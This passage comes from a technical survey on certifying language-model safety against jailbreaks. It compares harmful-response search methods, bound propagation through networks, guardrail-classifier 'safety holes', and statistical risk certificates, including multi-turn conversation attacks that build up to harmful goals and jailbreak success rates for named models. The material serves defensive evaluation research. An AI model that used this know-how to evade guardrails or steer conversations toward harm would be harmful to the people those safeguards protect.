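The choice of judge matters just as much. In tests on Llama 2 during development, the discovery rate was 35% with a word filter as the judge and between 52.6% and 70% with various small language models. The team chose the judge with the highest rate, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. This criterion is questionable, because a judge that mistakes harmless responses for jailbreaks also raises the rate. The judge's prompt design had agreed well with people in earlier work, which is better evidence for it. Lin and colleagues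 do not explain why the same judge model gave 70% for Llama 2 in these tests but 7.0% in the main experiment. The difference may come from the requests used.

Checking one language model judge against another may not reveal an error. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) compared harmfulness ratings from three large models with ratings from students and experts. The models' ratings agreed with each other but not with the human ratings.

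### When BOA finds nothing

BOA timed out on 69.5% of the requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 41.4% for the 70B version. These must be percentages of all 128 requests, because they correspond to 89 and 53 of that set but not to whole numbers of the requests left without a jailbreak. Subtracting the timeouts from the requests left without a jailbreak gives the number of searches that finished without finding one.

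| Outcome | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak found | 31 (24%) | 17 (13%) |
| Timeout | 89 (70%) | 53 (41%) |
| Search exhausted | 8 (6%) | 58 (45%) |

For the smaller model, BOA reached an Unsat answer on only 6% of the requests. The discovery rate was 24%, but most of the other 76% were unresolved, so they can't be assumed safe.

The larger model was easier to search exhaustively because its refusals were shorter and more predictable. It had an average of 1.77 allowed tokens per step and refused in about 12 tokens, while the smaller model had an average of 2.33 and took about 23 tokens to refuse. If every step had exactly the average number of branches, there would be roughly 950 paths of refusal length for the larger model and 280 million for the smaller one.

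The result of a finished search holds only for one prompt, in one exchange, under the judge used. Adding a single word to the prompt produces a different tree of possible responses, and the result does not rule out an attack that builds up over a conversation.

BOA speeds up top-p sampling by considering only the 512 most likely tokens at each step. Lin and colleagues argue that these usually include every token top-p would allow, which is plausible when most of the probability falls on a few tokens. When the probability is spread widely, top-p can allow more than 512 tokens, and BOA then skips part of the tree.

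The most serious gap is that the threshold applies to each response separately. A model can word the same harmful instructions in a huge number of ways, and these responses can add up to a considerable risk even if each one is unlikely.

A Sat answer from BOA proves that a model can fail, but an Unsat answer does not certify that the model is safe, because the pruning rule can miss qualifying responses and because a threshold on single responses does not limit their combined probability. Lin and colleagues list "model certification under extreme adversarial conditions" among BOA's uses in their abstract, and they suggest that organisations could prove that no jailbreak above a probability of $10^{-6}$ exists for a set of prompts. Their limitations section fits the evidence better, since it calls BOA "a falsification tool rather than a formal verifier of model safety".

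### Adding up the harmful responses

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but continue after the first harmful response and add up the probabilities of all the harmful responses they find. To decide where to search, they average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful example responses and, separately, over 64 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm, and the search expands paths that are both fairly likely and close to this direction.

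This guidance comes with no guarantee, but the sum is still a rigorous lower bound on the true total, because the program counts each response at its actual probability. Bad guidance only makes the program find less of that total, which loosens the bound.

In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the judge was a list of banned terms and each method could generate about 1,000 tokens. Sampling found no harmful responses, which gave an upper bound of about 4% to 5% on the probability of harm, with 95% confidence. The tree search proved that harm was possible, with lower bounds on its probability between $4 \times 10^{-19}$ and $6 \times 10^{-7}$, depending on the decoding settings.

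The search can also reveal failures that sampling would almost never find. In another experiment, it found an odd opening token that was rare but among the ten most likely, and the model produced banned content after it. A developer can use such responses for further training. But the method counts only harmful responses, so it cannot prove that a model is safe.

### Bounding the total from both sides

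BEAVER, the verifier of Wadhwa and colleagues, counts safe responses as well. At any moment, it has found some harmful responses with total probability $H$ and some safe ones with total probability $S$. The rest of the tree is unresolved and has probability $U$. Since all responses together have probability 1,

$$H + S + U = 1, \qquad H \le h(x) \le H + U = 1 - S$$

where $h(x)$ is the probability of a harmful response to the prompt $x$. The lower bound assumes that everything unresolved is safe, and the upper bound assumes that all of it is harmful. Suppose a search has found harmful responses worth 0.1% and safe ones worth 90%. The remaining 9.9% is unresolved, so the true probability of harm is between 0.1% and 10%. There is no confidence level, because the program calculates these probabilities instead of estimating them from samples.

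Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy model that writes computer commands. Someone asks it to list the files in a folder, and any command that deletes files, changes permissions or opens the password file counts as harmful. BEAVER always works on the most probable part of the tree that it has not yet resolved. These are the complete responses it classifies, in order:

| Response | Verdict | Probability | Bounds on harm so far |
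|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | safe | 0.30 | 0% to 70% |
| `ls` | safe | 0.18 | 0% to 52% |
| `echo ~` | safe | 0.10 | 0% to 42% |
| `rm -rf /home` | harmful | 0.09 | 9% to 42% |

This takes eight forward passes, each a single run of the network to get the probabilities of the next token. BEAVER then stops because no unresolved path has a probability above the user's tolerance of 0.08. The bounds are valid at every step, so the user could have stopped earlier and accepted a wider range.

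Expanding the most probable path first takes the fewest forward passes. To reach a given tolerance, any verifier of this type has to expand every unfinished path with a probability above that tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. At most 1,000 paths of any one length can have a probability above 0.001, so a 32-token response needs at most about 32,000 forward passes at that tolerance. In practice, the average was 538 for one task and 1,139 for another.

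BEAVER also ignores very unlikely tokens to save time, but unlike BOA, it adds their total probability to the unresolved part. This raises the upper bound on harm by about two percentage points on those two tasks, but the bound remains valid.

### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 300 prompts for each of three tasks: completing sentences without toxic language, continuing code without security flaws, and not revealing email addresses from a leaked collection. Each prompt came with adversarial instructions meant to make the model fail. BEAVER classified a prompt as risky if it proved that the probability of a violation was above 10%, as safe if it proved that the probability was at most 10%, and as open if it proved neither. The table gives the results for toxic language.

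| Model | Risky | Safe | Open | Average bounds on toxic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 9.2% to 31.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 21.4% to 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 60.6% to 99.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 68.3% to 96.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 76.3% to 97.8% |

These guarantees apply to real models of up to 70 billion parameters and take about two minutes per prompt. They also show clear differences between the models. But "safe" here allows a violation in one response out of ten, which is little protection against an attacker who can sample repeatedly. On the coding task, between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts remained undecided for each model.

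BEAVER's search is much more efficient than sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues compared it with a program that samples complete responses and counts the probability of each distinct one once, which gives equally valid bounds. On toxic language, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky, with 4.4 times fewer forward passes. Much of the difference comes from repeated samples, because drawing the same response again takes as much computation as drawing a new one but doesn't tighten the bounds. The team also wrote its own version of the method of Nazeri and colleagues and ran it on 50 prompts per task with two of the models. This version certified between 6 and 20 prompts as risky in each test, against 8 to 47 for BEAVER, and by design it could not certify any as safe.

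Tightening the bounds soon takes much more computation. For toxic language with Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap between the two bounds from 26.8 percentage points to 22.4 to 17.8, but raised the average number of forward passes per prompt from 82 to 561 to 4,068. If this trend continued, narrowing the gap to 10 points would take more than 100,000 forward passes. To prove that harm occurs in fewer than one response in a thousand, a developer would need the responses that the search had checked and found safe to account for at least 99.9% of the probability.

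Length is an even bigger obstacle. The responses in these tests had at most 16 or 32 tokens, and BEAVER treated a response as complete when it reached the limit, so anything harmful after that point did not count. If each token in a partial response has probability 0.8, the probability of the whole sequence falls below 0.001 after 31 tokens. If a chatbot's answers run to several hundred tokens, a search with that tolerance may never reach the end of one. It would then have no safe responses to count, so its upper bound on the probability of harm would stay near 100%. Harmful instructions are often this long, but a leaked email address is short enough to check in full.

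### Why "harmful" is harder to check than a banned word

In the toy example, BEAVER could have stopped extending a response as soon as it contained `rm` or `chmod`, because nothing added later can make those commands acceptable. It would then have counted their full probability of 17% as harmful, needed five forward passes instead of eight, and produced bounds of 17% to 42%.

This shortcut requires that once the beginning of a response violates the rule, every continuation violates it too. A ban on certain words has this property, and some other rules can be reworded to have it. For example, "the response is a date like 2024-10-15" lacks the property because "2024" violates the rule but can still become a valid date. Rewording the rule as "the response can still be completed to a valid date" gives it the property.

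Harmfulness in the ordinary sense does not always persist as a response continues. A response may begin with a false and dangerous claim and then explain why it is wrong. A toxicity classifier can also give a text a lower score once more words follow. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore count a response as toxic if *any* beginning of it scores above the cut-off. This gives the rule the persistence it needs, but it also changes the rule, so that an insult the speaker takes back in the same sentence now counts as a violation. For insecure code, they assume that a flaw, once matched, persists in every continuation. Nazeri and colleagues build the same assumption into their definition of harm.

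If the assumption is false, the lower bound on harm may be too high, because the program has counted some responses as harmful that would have turned out safe. The upper bound is still valid because it depends only on complete responses that the judge found safe. A safety certificate therefore doesn't need the assumption, but a proof of risk that uses the shortcut does.

There is no matching shortcut for safe responses, because a search has to follow each one to the end before counting it as safe. In one of the responses that BOA found, a model declined to write a series of posts calling global warming a hoax, offered a sample of what such posts might look like, and then wrote them. Counting the opening refusal as safe would have been wrong. Proving safety therefore takes more computation than proving risk. When Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance on the coding task from 0.01 to 0.0001,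 the number of prompts certified as risky rose only from 100 to 108, while the number certified as safe rose from 24 to 93.

Refusals are particularly hard to certify because a model can word them in many ways. The team tested this with two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They sampled chains for requests to produce toxic text and ran BEAVER on the answer that followed each chain. After the model had decided to refuse, only 6 of 103 answers were risky for one model and 9 of 301 for the other. But BEAVER could certify only 45 of the 103 answers as safe, and 1 of the 301. Most of the others remained undecided because each wording of the refusal was too improbable for the search to reach.

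## Proofs about the network's internal computation

BOA and BEAVER run a network on one prompt at a time, so each result holds only for that prompt. A neural-network verifier instead bounds the network's outputs for a whole set of inputs. If someone could compute such bounds for a guardrail classifier over every prompt in a threat model, the bounds could prove that none of those prompts gets past the classifier.

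### How bounds pass through a network

A network is a chain of layers. Most layers multiply the incoming numbers by fixed weights and add up the results. Between them are simple non-linear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the main practical approach, *bound propagation*. It works as follows:

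1. The user describes a set of inputs, usually by giving a range for each input number.
2. For each layer in turn, the verifier calculates ranges that are certain to contain every value the layer can produce.
3. The verifier checks the property against the ranges at the output. If the property holds for everything in those ranges, it holds for every input in the set. If not, the answer is "unknown".

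A small example from their paper shows how the ranges become too wide. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between $-1$ and 1. The first layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, both between $-2$ and 2. The second layer computes $z = y_1 + y_2$. Interval bound propagation adds the two ranges and concludes that $z$ lies between $-4$ and 4. But $z = 2x_1$, so it lies between $-2$ and 2. As with $a - a$ earlier, the method treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as unrelated, although they cannot both be 2.

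The error grows with depth. Suppose the second layer also computes $y_1 - y_2$, and the network repeats this pair of layers. Each pair doubles the true range but quadruples the calculated one. After 20 layers, the calculated range is 1,024 times too wide.

A tighter method called CROWN bounds each output with linear formulas in the original inputs, so it gets the exact answer in this example. But ReLU is not linear, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If the input to a ReLU can be anything from $-2$ to 2, the upper line gives 1 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0, and this error carries into the bounds for later layers.

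Replacing CROWN's bounds with looser interval bounds in some inner layers saves memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured how this affects the output bounds of small networks that classify handwritten digits. The output bounds were practically identical for the shallowest network (256×2), but differed by up to 5.6 for the 256×4 network and up to 792 for the 256×6 network. The looser bounds were still sound, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything useful.

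A verifier can remove the error at a ReLU by splitting the problem into two cases. The output is 0 if the input is negative and equals the input otherwise, so both cases are linear. However, each split can double the number of cases, so 300 ReLUs could require about $10^{90}$ cases. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives this exponential growth as one reason why early exact methods did not scale to large networks.

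Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reduced the problem in *Reluplex* by delaying the splits for as long as possible. They tested their solver on networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, which were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse. They also proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, by turning a standard hard logic problem into a question about a network. Chen and colleagues add that no efficient approximation method works in the worst case either, and they present randomized smoothing as the alternative researchers proposed for large models.

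### Why transformers are harder

Language models are *transformers*, a type of network built around a step called attention. Attention sets how much one token influences another by multiplying numbers calculated from the first token by numbers calculated from the second. Both factors depend on the input, so the product isn't linear, and each attention layer contains a very large number of these products.

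*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first robustness verifier for transformers. The verifier encloses each product between two planes. If the factors $q$ and $k$ both lie between $-1$ and $1$, one valid upper bound on $qk$ is $q - k + 1$. At $q = 1$ and $k = -1$, this bound is $3$, although the product is $-1$. Another valid upper bound, $k - q + 1$, is exact at that point but equals $3$ at $q = -1$ and $k = 1$, where the product is also $-1$.

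*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) blends the two planes and adjusts the mixture separately for each product. On six-layer transformers, this method could certify input changes up to 3.6 times as large as the method of Shi and colleagues could.

The models in these tests are tiny by current standards. The largest are TinyBERT, which has four layers, and a six-layer transformer that represents each token with 512 numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small chatbot model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Liu and colleagues say transformer verification is "at a very early stage".

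The property they verify is also very different from jailbreak resistance. Their models classify reviews as positive or negative, and the adversary may change only one word, by moving its *embedding* (the list of numbers that represents it) a limited distance. This does not cover an attacker who appends 20 tokens. A verifier could allow any token at a given position by using a box around the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, but a box that large would probably make the bounds useless. Verifying a chatbot's responses would be harder still, because the verifier would have to pass the bounds through the network again for every token the chatbot generates.

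### How hard exact verification can get

Better bounds will not produce a fast, exact verifier for all transformers. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study a basic question: given a transformer that accepts or rejects text, is there any input that it accepts? Asking whether a filter lets through any prompt containing a certain phrase is a question of this kind. The difficulty depends on the assumptions:

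- With unlimited input length and exact arithmetic, the problem is undecidable for a class of transformers that theorists often study. No program can answer correctly for every transformer in the class.
- With a limit on input length, a program can always find the answer, but the problem is at least NP-complete for classes that include those transformers.
- With numbers of fixed size, as in real computers, the problem is decidable even without a length limit. It is NEXPTIME-hard, which means that the time needed can grow exponentially or worse with the size of the transformer.

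Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, prove an even stronger lower bound for a simplified transformer in which attention selects a single token. They show that a small transformer of this kind can check whether its input counts correctly up to a very large number. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with a parameter $n$, but the shortest input it accepts can have at least $2^{2^n}$ tokens, which is more than four billion for $n = 5$. Under standard assumptions, deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

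These results apply to methods that must give a correct answer for every transformer, including ones designed to be difficult. They do not show that a particular trained filter is impossible to verify. A deployed model has a maximum input length, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces giant counters. Sälzer and colleagues point out that undecidability does not rule out incomplete methods. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformers that cannot contain giant counters, but they say transformers are for now "largely out of reach" of practical verification tools.

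### Verifying only the last layer

Kezins and colleagues avoid these difficulties by verifying only the final layer of a guardrail classifier. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect harmful content. The final layer multiplies each number in its input by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. The sigmoid function then converts this total into a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier labels the content harmful if the score is above a chosen threshold.

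To define a harmful region, the team ran 10,000 toxic examples through each classifier and recorded the numbers that reached the final layer. They treated each example's numbers as the coordinates of a point, rotated the axes to fit the points closely, and drew a box around them. If the classifier scores every point in the box above the threshold, the whole region is verified.

The lowest score in the box is easy to find. The sigmoid always rises with the sum, so the lowest score occurs where the sum is lowest, and each coordinate contributes to the sum separately:

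$$\text{lowest sum} = b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight for coordinate $i$, $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper ends of the box in that coordinate, and $b$ is the constant. The formula uses the lower end where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. The result is exact and requires only one pass through the coordinates.

For example, suppose a classifier has weights 2 and $-1$, a constant of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. Four harmful examples lie at (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 4). Their sums are 1, 5, 5 and 1, which give scores of 0.73 or 0.99, so the classifier gets all four right. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 4 in the second. The lowest sum in the box is $-1$, at the corner (1, 4), where the score is 0.27. The classifier therefore fails the test at that corner, although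 none of the examples lies there.

In the experiments, every box contained a point that the classifier would label harmless, which Kezins and colleagues call a "safety hole". This was true for single boxes and for sets of smaller boxes around clusters of examples, at both thresholds they tried for each classifier.

The proof was not needed to show that the single boxes fail, because the box contains all 10,000 examples and the classifiers had already misjudged some of them. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds. The team cites these examples as evidence that the holes are real. They do show that the classifiers miss some harmful text, but running the classifiers on the examples is enough to show that. It would be more informative to leave out the misclassified examples and check whether the box still fails.

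### Whether a hole is an attack

The method cannot convert a hole back into text, so nobody knows which of these points an attacker could reach. Only finitely many prompts fit within a model's length limit, but a box with any width contains infinitely many points, so most of them correspond to no prompt. The lowest corner is especially unlikely to correspond to one, because all the coordinates (4,096 for Llama) would have to take their least favourable values at once.

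*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves a related result about activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers directly while it runs. Steering almost surely puts the model into a state that no prompt can produce. The paper leaves open how close these states are to the ones that natural prompts produce. That distance matters for holes too, because the classifier's score changes gradually from point to point, so a prompt that lands close enough to a hole would also get through. Finding a hole in a box is therefore a reason to look for an attack, but doesn't prove that one exists.

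The opposite problem is that harmful prompts can fall outside the box. To measure this, Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 harmful examples and checked them against 100 new ones from the same dataset. The single box for GPT-2 contained 83% of the new examples, but the one for Llama contained only 23%. Several smaller boxes raised Llama's figure to 28% at best. Even if the single Llama box had passed the test, the result would have covered less than a quarter of ordinary harmful examples. It could cover even fewer adversarial prompts, since they are meant to make harmful requests look different to the classifier.

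The team attributes the low figure to Llama spreading its representations of harm widely, and also lists the number of dimensions as a limitation. The number of dimensions alone could explain much of the low figure. In any one coordinate, a new example has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the previous 9,900. If the coordinates were independent, a new example would fall inside the box about 86% of the time with 768 coordinates, as in the standard small GPT-2, and about 44% of the time with 4,096. Real coordinates are not independent, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that boxes will cover less as models get wider.

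A box can also include harmless examples along with the harmful ones. The box for GPT-2 had a precision of 56%, so a classifier could pass the test on it only by also flagging the many harmless examples inside.

Turning a successful test into a certificate about prompts also requires a proof that every prompt in the threat model produces activations inside the box. That proof requires computing bounds through all the earlier layers, which this method was designed to avoid.

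### Coverage under a fitted distribution

Kezins and colleagues also tried a probabilistic version, in which they fitted one or three Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) to the 10,000 points instead of drawing a box. They then calculated how much of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. The table shows this coverage at the threshold that best separated the test examples and at one low enough to catch all 100 harmful test examples. The two thresholds are the same for Llama.

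| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Coverage at optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Harmful test examples caught at optimal threshold | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Second threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Coverage at second threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

These percentages describe the fitted Gaussians, which may not match the classifier's real inputs. BERT caught 86% of the harmful test examples, but its calculated coverage was 55%. The team chose the threshold using those same examples, so the 86% is somewhat inflated. Still, the 31-point gap suggests that a single Gaussian fits BERT's data poorly.

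BERT's 100% coverage at the lower threshold does not guarantee that it will flag every harmful input either. The figure must be rounded, because a Gaussian gives some probability to scores below any threshold. At least one of the 10,000 known harmful examples scored only 0.070. The lower threshold also makes the classifier much less useful, because it flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test examples, compared with six at the optimal threshold.

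### Compact proofs from understanding a mechanism

Bound propagation uses a network's weights but no explanation of what the network has learned. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to find such explanations by working out which algorithm the weights carry out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used an explanation of this kind to shorten proofs about a very small transformer.

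The transformer had one layer and one attention head, and represented each token with 32 numbers. Its task was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The team trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies averaged 99.92% accuracy. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check every one.

The team found that the models solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. The attention weight grows about 3.4-fold each time a number increases by one, so the largest number usually dominates.

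This structure reduces the number of cases a proof has to check. Attention produces a weighted average, so the output for the input 20, 50, 30, 10 is a blend of the outputs for simpler inputs, such as 20, 50, 20, 10 and 30, 50, 30, 10. If the model answers 50 on all the relevant simpler inputs, it must also answer 50 on the original. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example by treating all numbers well below the largest as one group and assuming the worst about it.

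| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers and simplify further | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The shorter proofs lose much more, because the explanation describes the model only approximately. Among proofs of the same type, Gross and colleagues obtained better bounds for models that matched the explanation more closely.

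These proofs bound average accuracy, which is weaker than the worst-case guarantee that a safety certificate needs. A proof of 95.3% accuracy still allows the model to be wrong on about 787,000 inputs, and an adversary would look for those. A worst-case version would have to prove that the model makes no errors on any input the threat model allows.

Errors also build up here in much the same way as in interval bounds. The explanation leaves a small, noise-like remainder in each weight matrix. These remainders mostly cancel out when the model runs, but without knowing why, a proof must allow for the most damaging combination. When Gross and colleagues simplified four matrices separately, the combined error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out, and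 suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour, which would no longer be worst-case guarantees.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later works that use compact proofs, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and by Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. It presents the method mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a good explanation should give a tight bound with a short proof. Explanations can be judged this way on models too small to need a safety certificate. Gross and colleagues' models had no feed-forward layers, which make up much of an ordinary language model, and they left extending the method to larger models for future work.

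## Certificates over a chosen distribution of prompts

Proofs that cover a network's whole computation have so far worked only for models far smaller than a modern chatbot. Sampling works for models of any size because the tester only has to send prompts and judge the responses, but the result applies to an average over prompts, not to each prompt.

A *statistical certificate* is a confidence bound on how often a system fails when prompts come from a stated distribution. A tester produces one as follows:

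1. Fix a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts, such as a random draw from last month's traffic or the output of a program that writes prompts at random.
2. Draw $n$ prompts independently and sample one response to each.
3. Count the responses that the safety judge classifies as harmful. Call this number $k$.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate $q$.

The failure rate is the average of $h(x)$, the probability of a harmful response to prompt $x$:

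$$q = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(x)]$$

### How many clean samples a bound needs

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the failure rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. At 95% confidence, its ends $q_L$ and $q_U$ solve

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n, q_U) \le k] = 0.025, \qquad \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n, q_L) \ge k] = 0.025$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n, q)$ is the number of failures in $n$ independent tests with failure rate $q$. If the true rate were above $q_U$, a count as low as $k$ would have less than a 2.5% chance. (When $k = 0$, the lower end is simply 0.)

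A tester who cares only about the upper end can put the whole 5% there. With no failures, the equation becomes

$$(1 - q_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad q_U \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, if 3,000 samples contain no harmful response, the failure rate is at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Three harmful responses among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.26%.

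By the same rule, a bound of $10^{-9}$ needs about three billion clean samples, or 1.5 trillion tokens if each exchange takes 500 tokens.

### The same problem in older software

Engineers faced the problem of needing too many tests long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that statistical methods cannot feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software because of the amount of testing required. If each test takes one hour of operation, three billion tests would take a single machine about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from failures recorded during testing, do not remove the need for this much testing.

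Butler and Finelli also criticized relying on redundancy. Suppose a model and its guardrail classifier each fail on one prompt in 30,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail together on about one prompt in 900 million. But an oddly worded request may well confuse both, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failure rates are this low. Measuring the joint failure rate directly would again take billions of tests.

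Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore (2014) replies in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The two positions are compatible, since a modest reliability target needs far fewer tests than a high one.

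Three billion tests are less impractical for a chatbot, because many copies can run at once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries every day. The judge's errors would be a serious obstacle at that scale. With one false alarm per million responses, it would flag about 3,000 harmless responses in three billion, and people would have to check them. If it missed half of all harmful responses, a bound of $10^{-9}$ would really be $2 \times 10^{-9}$.

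### Certified risk in conversation

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies statistical certificates to whole conversations. Over several turns, an attacker can lead up to a harmful request with messages that each look innocent. The paper's framework, C3LLM, bounds the probability that a conversation drawn from a stated distribution produces at least one response that reveals the harmful information.

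The main experiments used 68 harmful goals from a published benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, three language models suggested related people or books and wrote questions about them. A goal about explosives might lead to Alfred Nobel, and then to a question about his main contribution to history. The team kept 100 questions per goal and built a graph linking any two that were similar in meaning but not near-duplicates. A hundred questions allow about nine billion different five-question conversations in which no question repeats.

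A Markov process, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state, chooses the questions. The state here consists of the current question and the set of questions already used. Wang and colleagues define three kinds of distribution:

- Random node draws each question from all the unused ones and ignores the links. In the experiments, each question also had a 20% chance of getting a known jailbreak text in front of it.
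- Graph path moves only along links, so the conversation stays on a topic. The program chooses the last question first and works backwards, which lets it force the conversation to end close to the harmful goal. The team tested this kind with and without the forced ending.
- Adaptive with rejection takes the model's refusals into account. After an answer, it favours questions closer to the harmful goal, and after a refusal, it favours questions further away.

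For each goal and distribution, the team sampled 50 conversations, used GPT-4o as the judge and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The table gives the median interval over the cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random, with jailbreaks | Path | Path with harmful ending | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7% | 0.1% to 11% | 0.1% to 11% | 0% to 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% to 21% | 12% to 37% | 20% to 47% | 20% to 47% |
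| gpt-oss-120b | 9% to 31% | 23% to 51% | 31% to 60% | 32% to 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% to 66% | 26% to 55% | 43% to 72% | 39% to 68% |
| Mistral Large | 65% to 89% | 40% to 69% | 53% to 81% | 57% to 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% to 94% | 47% to 75% | 54% to 81% | 54% to 81% |

Developers released all six models in 2024 or 2025, so these figures do not describe the current generation. They do show how much the choice of distribution affects the measured risk. For Claude Sonnet 4, the upper end of the interval under random questions is about equal to the lower end of the interval under the harmful ending. A developer free to choose the distribution could therefore report a much lower risk for the same model.

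The confidence level applies to each interval separately. The main experiments produced 1,632 intervals (68 goals, four distributions and six models), so on average up to about 80 of them would miss the true rate.

Wang and colleagues also sent each question on its own. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound exceeded the single-question rate by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 cases. They conclude that single-turn tests substantially underestimate risk. Part of the gap is expected because a conversation counts as harmful if any of its responses is harmful. The lower bound exceeded the rate for fixed five-question sequences by the same margin in only 22 of the 160 cases.

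### Why a lower bound can condemn a model but not clear it

An average cannot exceed the maximum, so

$$q \le \max_{x} h(x)$$

If at least 72% of conversations under some distribution are harmful, then at least one conversation has at least a 72% chance of producing harm. Worst-case robustness over those conversations is therefore at most 28%, at the stated confidence and provided the judge's labels are correct. A high lower bound on average risk is evidence against the model's safety under any threat model that includes those conversations.

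An upper bound on the average does not limit the maximum, and a lower bound of zero adds no information because a rate cannot be negative. Nova Premier's interval of 0% to 7% is the Clopper–Pearson interval for 50 conversations with no harmful ones. The true rate could still be one in 14, in which case an attacker would need 14 conversations on average to succeed.

Wang and colleagues did not try to bound the worst case. They reason that the space of conversations is so large that every language model has a catastrophic one somewhere in it, so asking whether one exists would not help compare models. That seems right for the models they tested, but they assume the failure that a worst-case certificate would have to rule out.

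### What certification costs in tokens

The Clopper–Pearson calculation assumes that the tester fixed the sample size in advance. Stopping as soon as the results look good invalidates it. A sequential test fixes the stopping rule instead, so it can end early when the evidence is clear. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (Jie Wang, 2026) uses a classical sequential test to calculate how many tokens certification takes.

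The tester chooses a target reliability $p_1$, a lower threshold $p_0$ and an error probability $\varepsilon$. A system at or above $p_1$ should pass and one at or below $p_0$ should fail, each with at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of the wrong verdict. The test guarantees nothing for a system in between and may take much longer on it.

Suppose the target is a failure rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 0.2% and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. Each harmless response adds about 0.001 to a running score, and each harmful one subtracts about 0.69. The system passes when the score reaches 3.66 and fails when it reaches $-3.66$. With no harmful responses, it passes after about 3,660 responses. Each harmful response takes about 690 harmless ones to offset.

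For a system exactly at the target, the main term in the expected number of queries is

$$\frac{1}{D}\,\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon/2}$$

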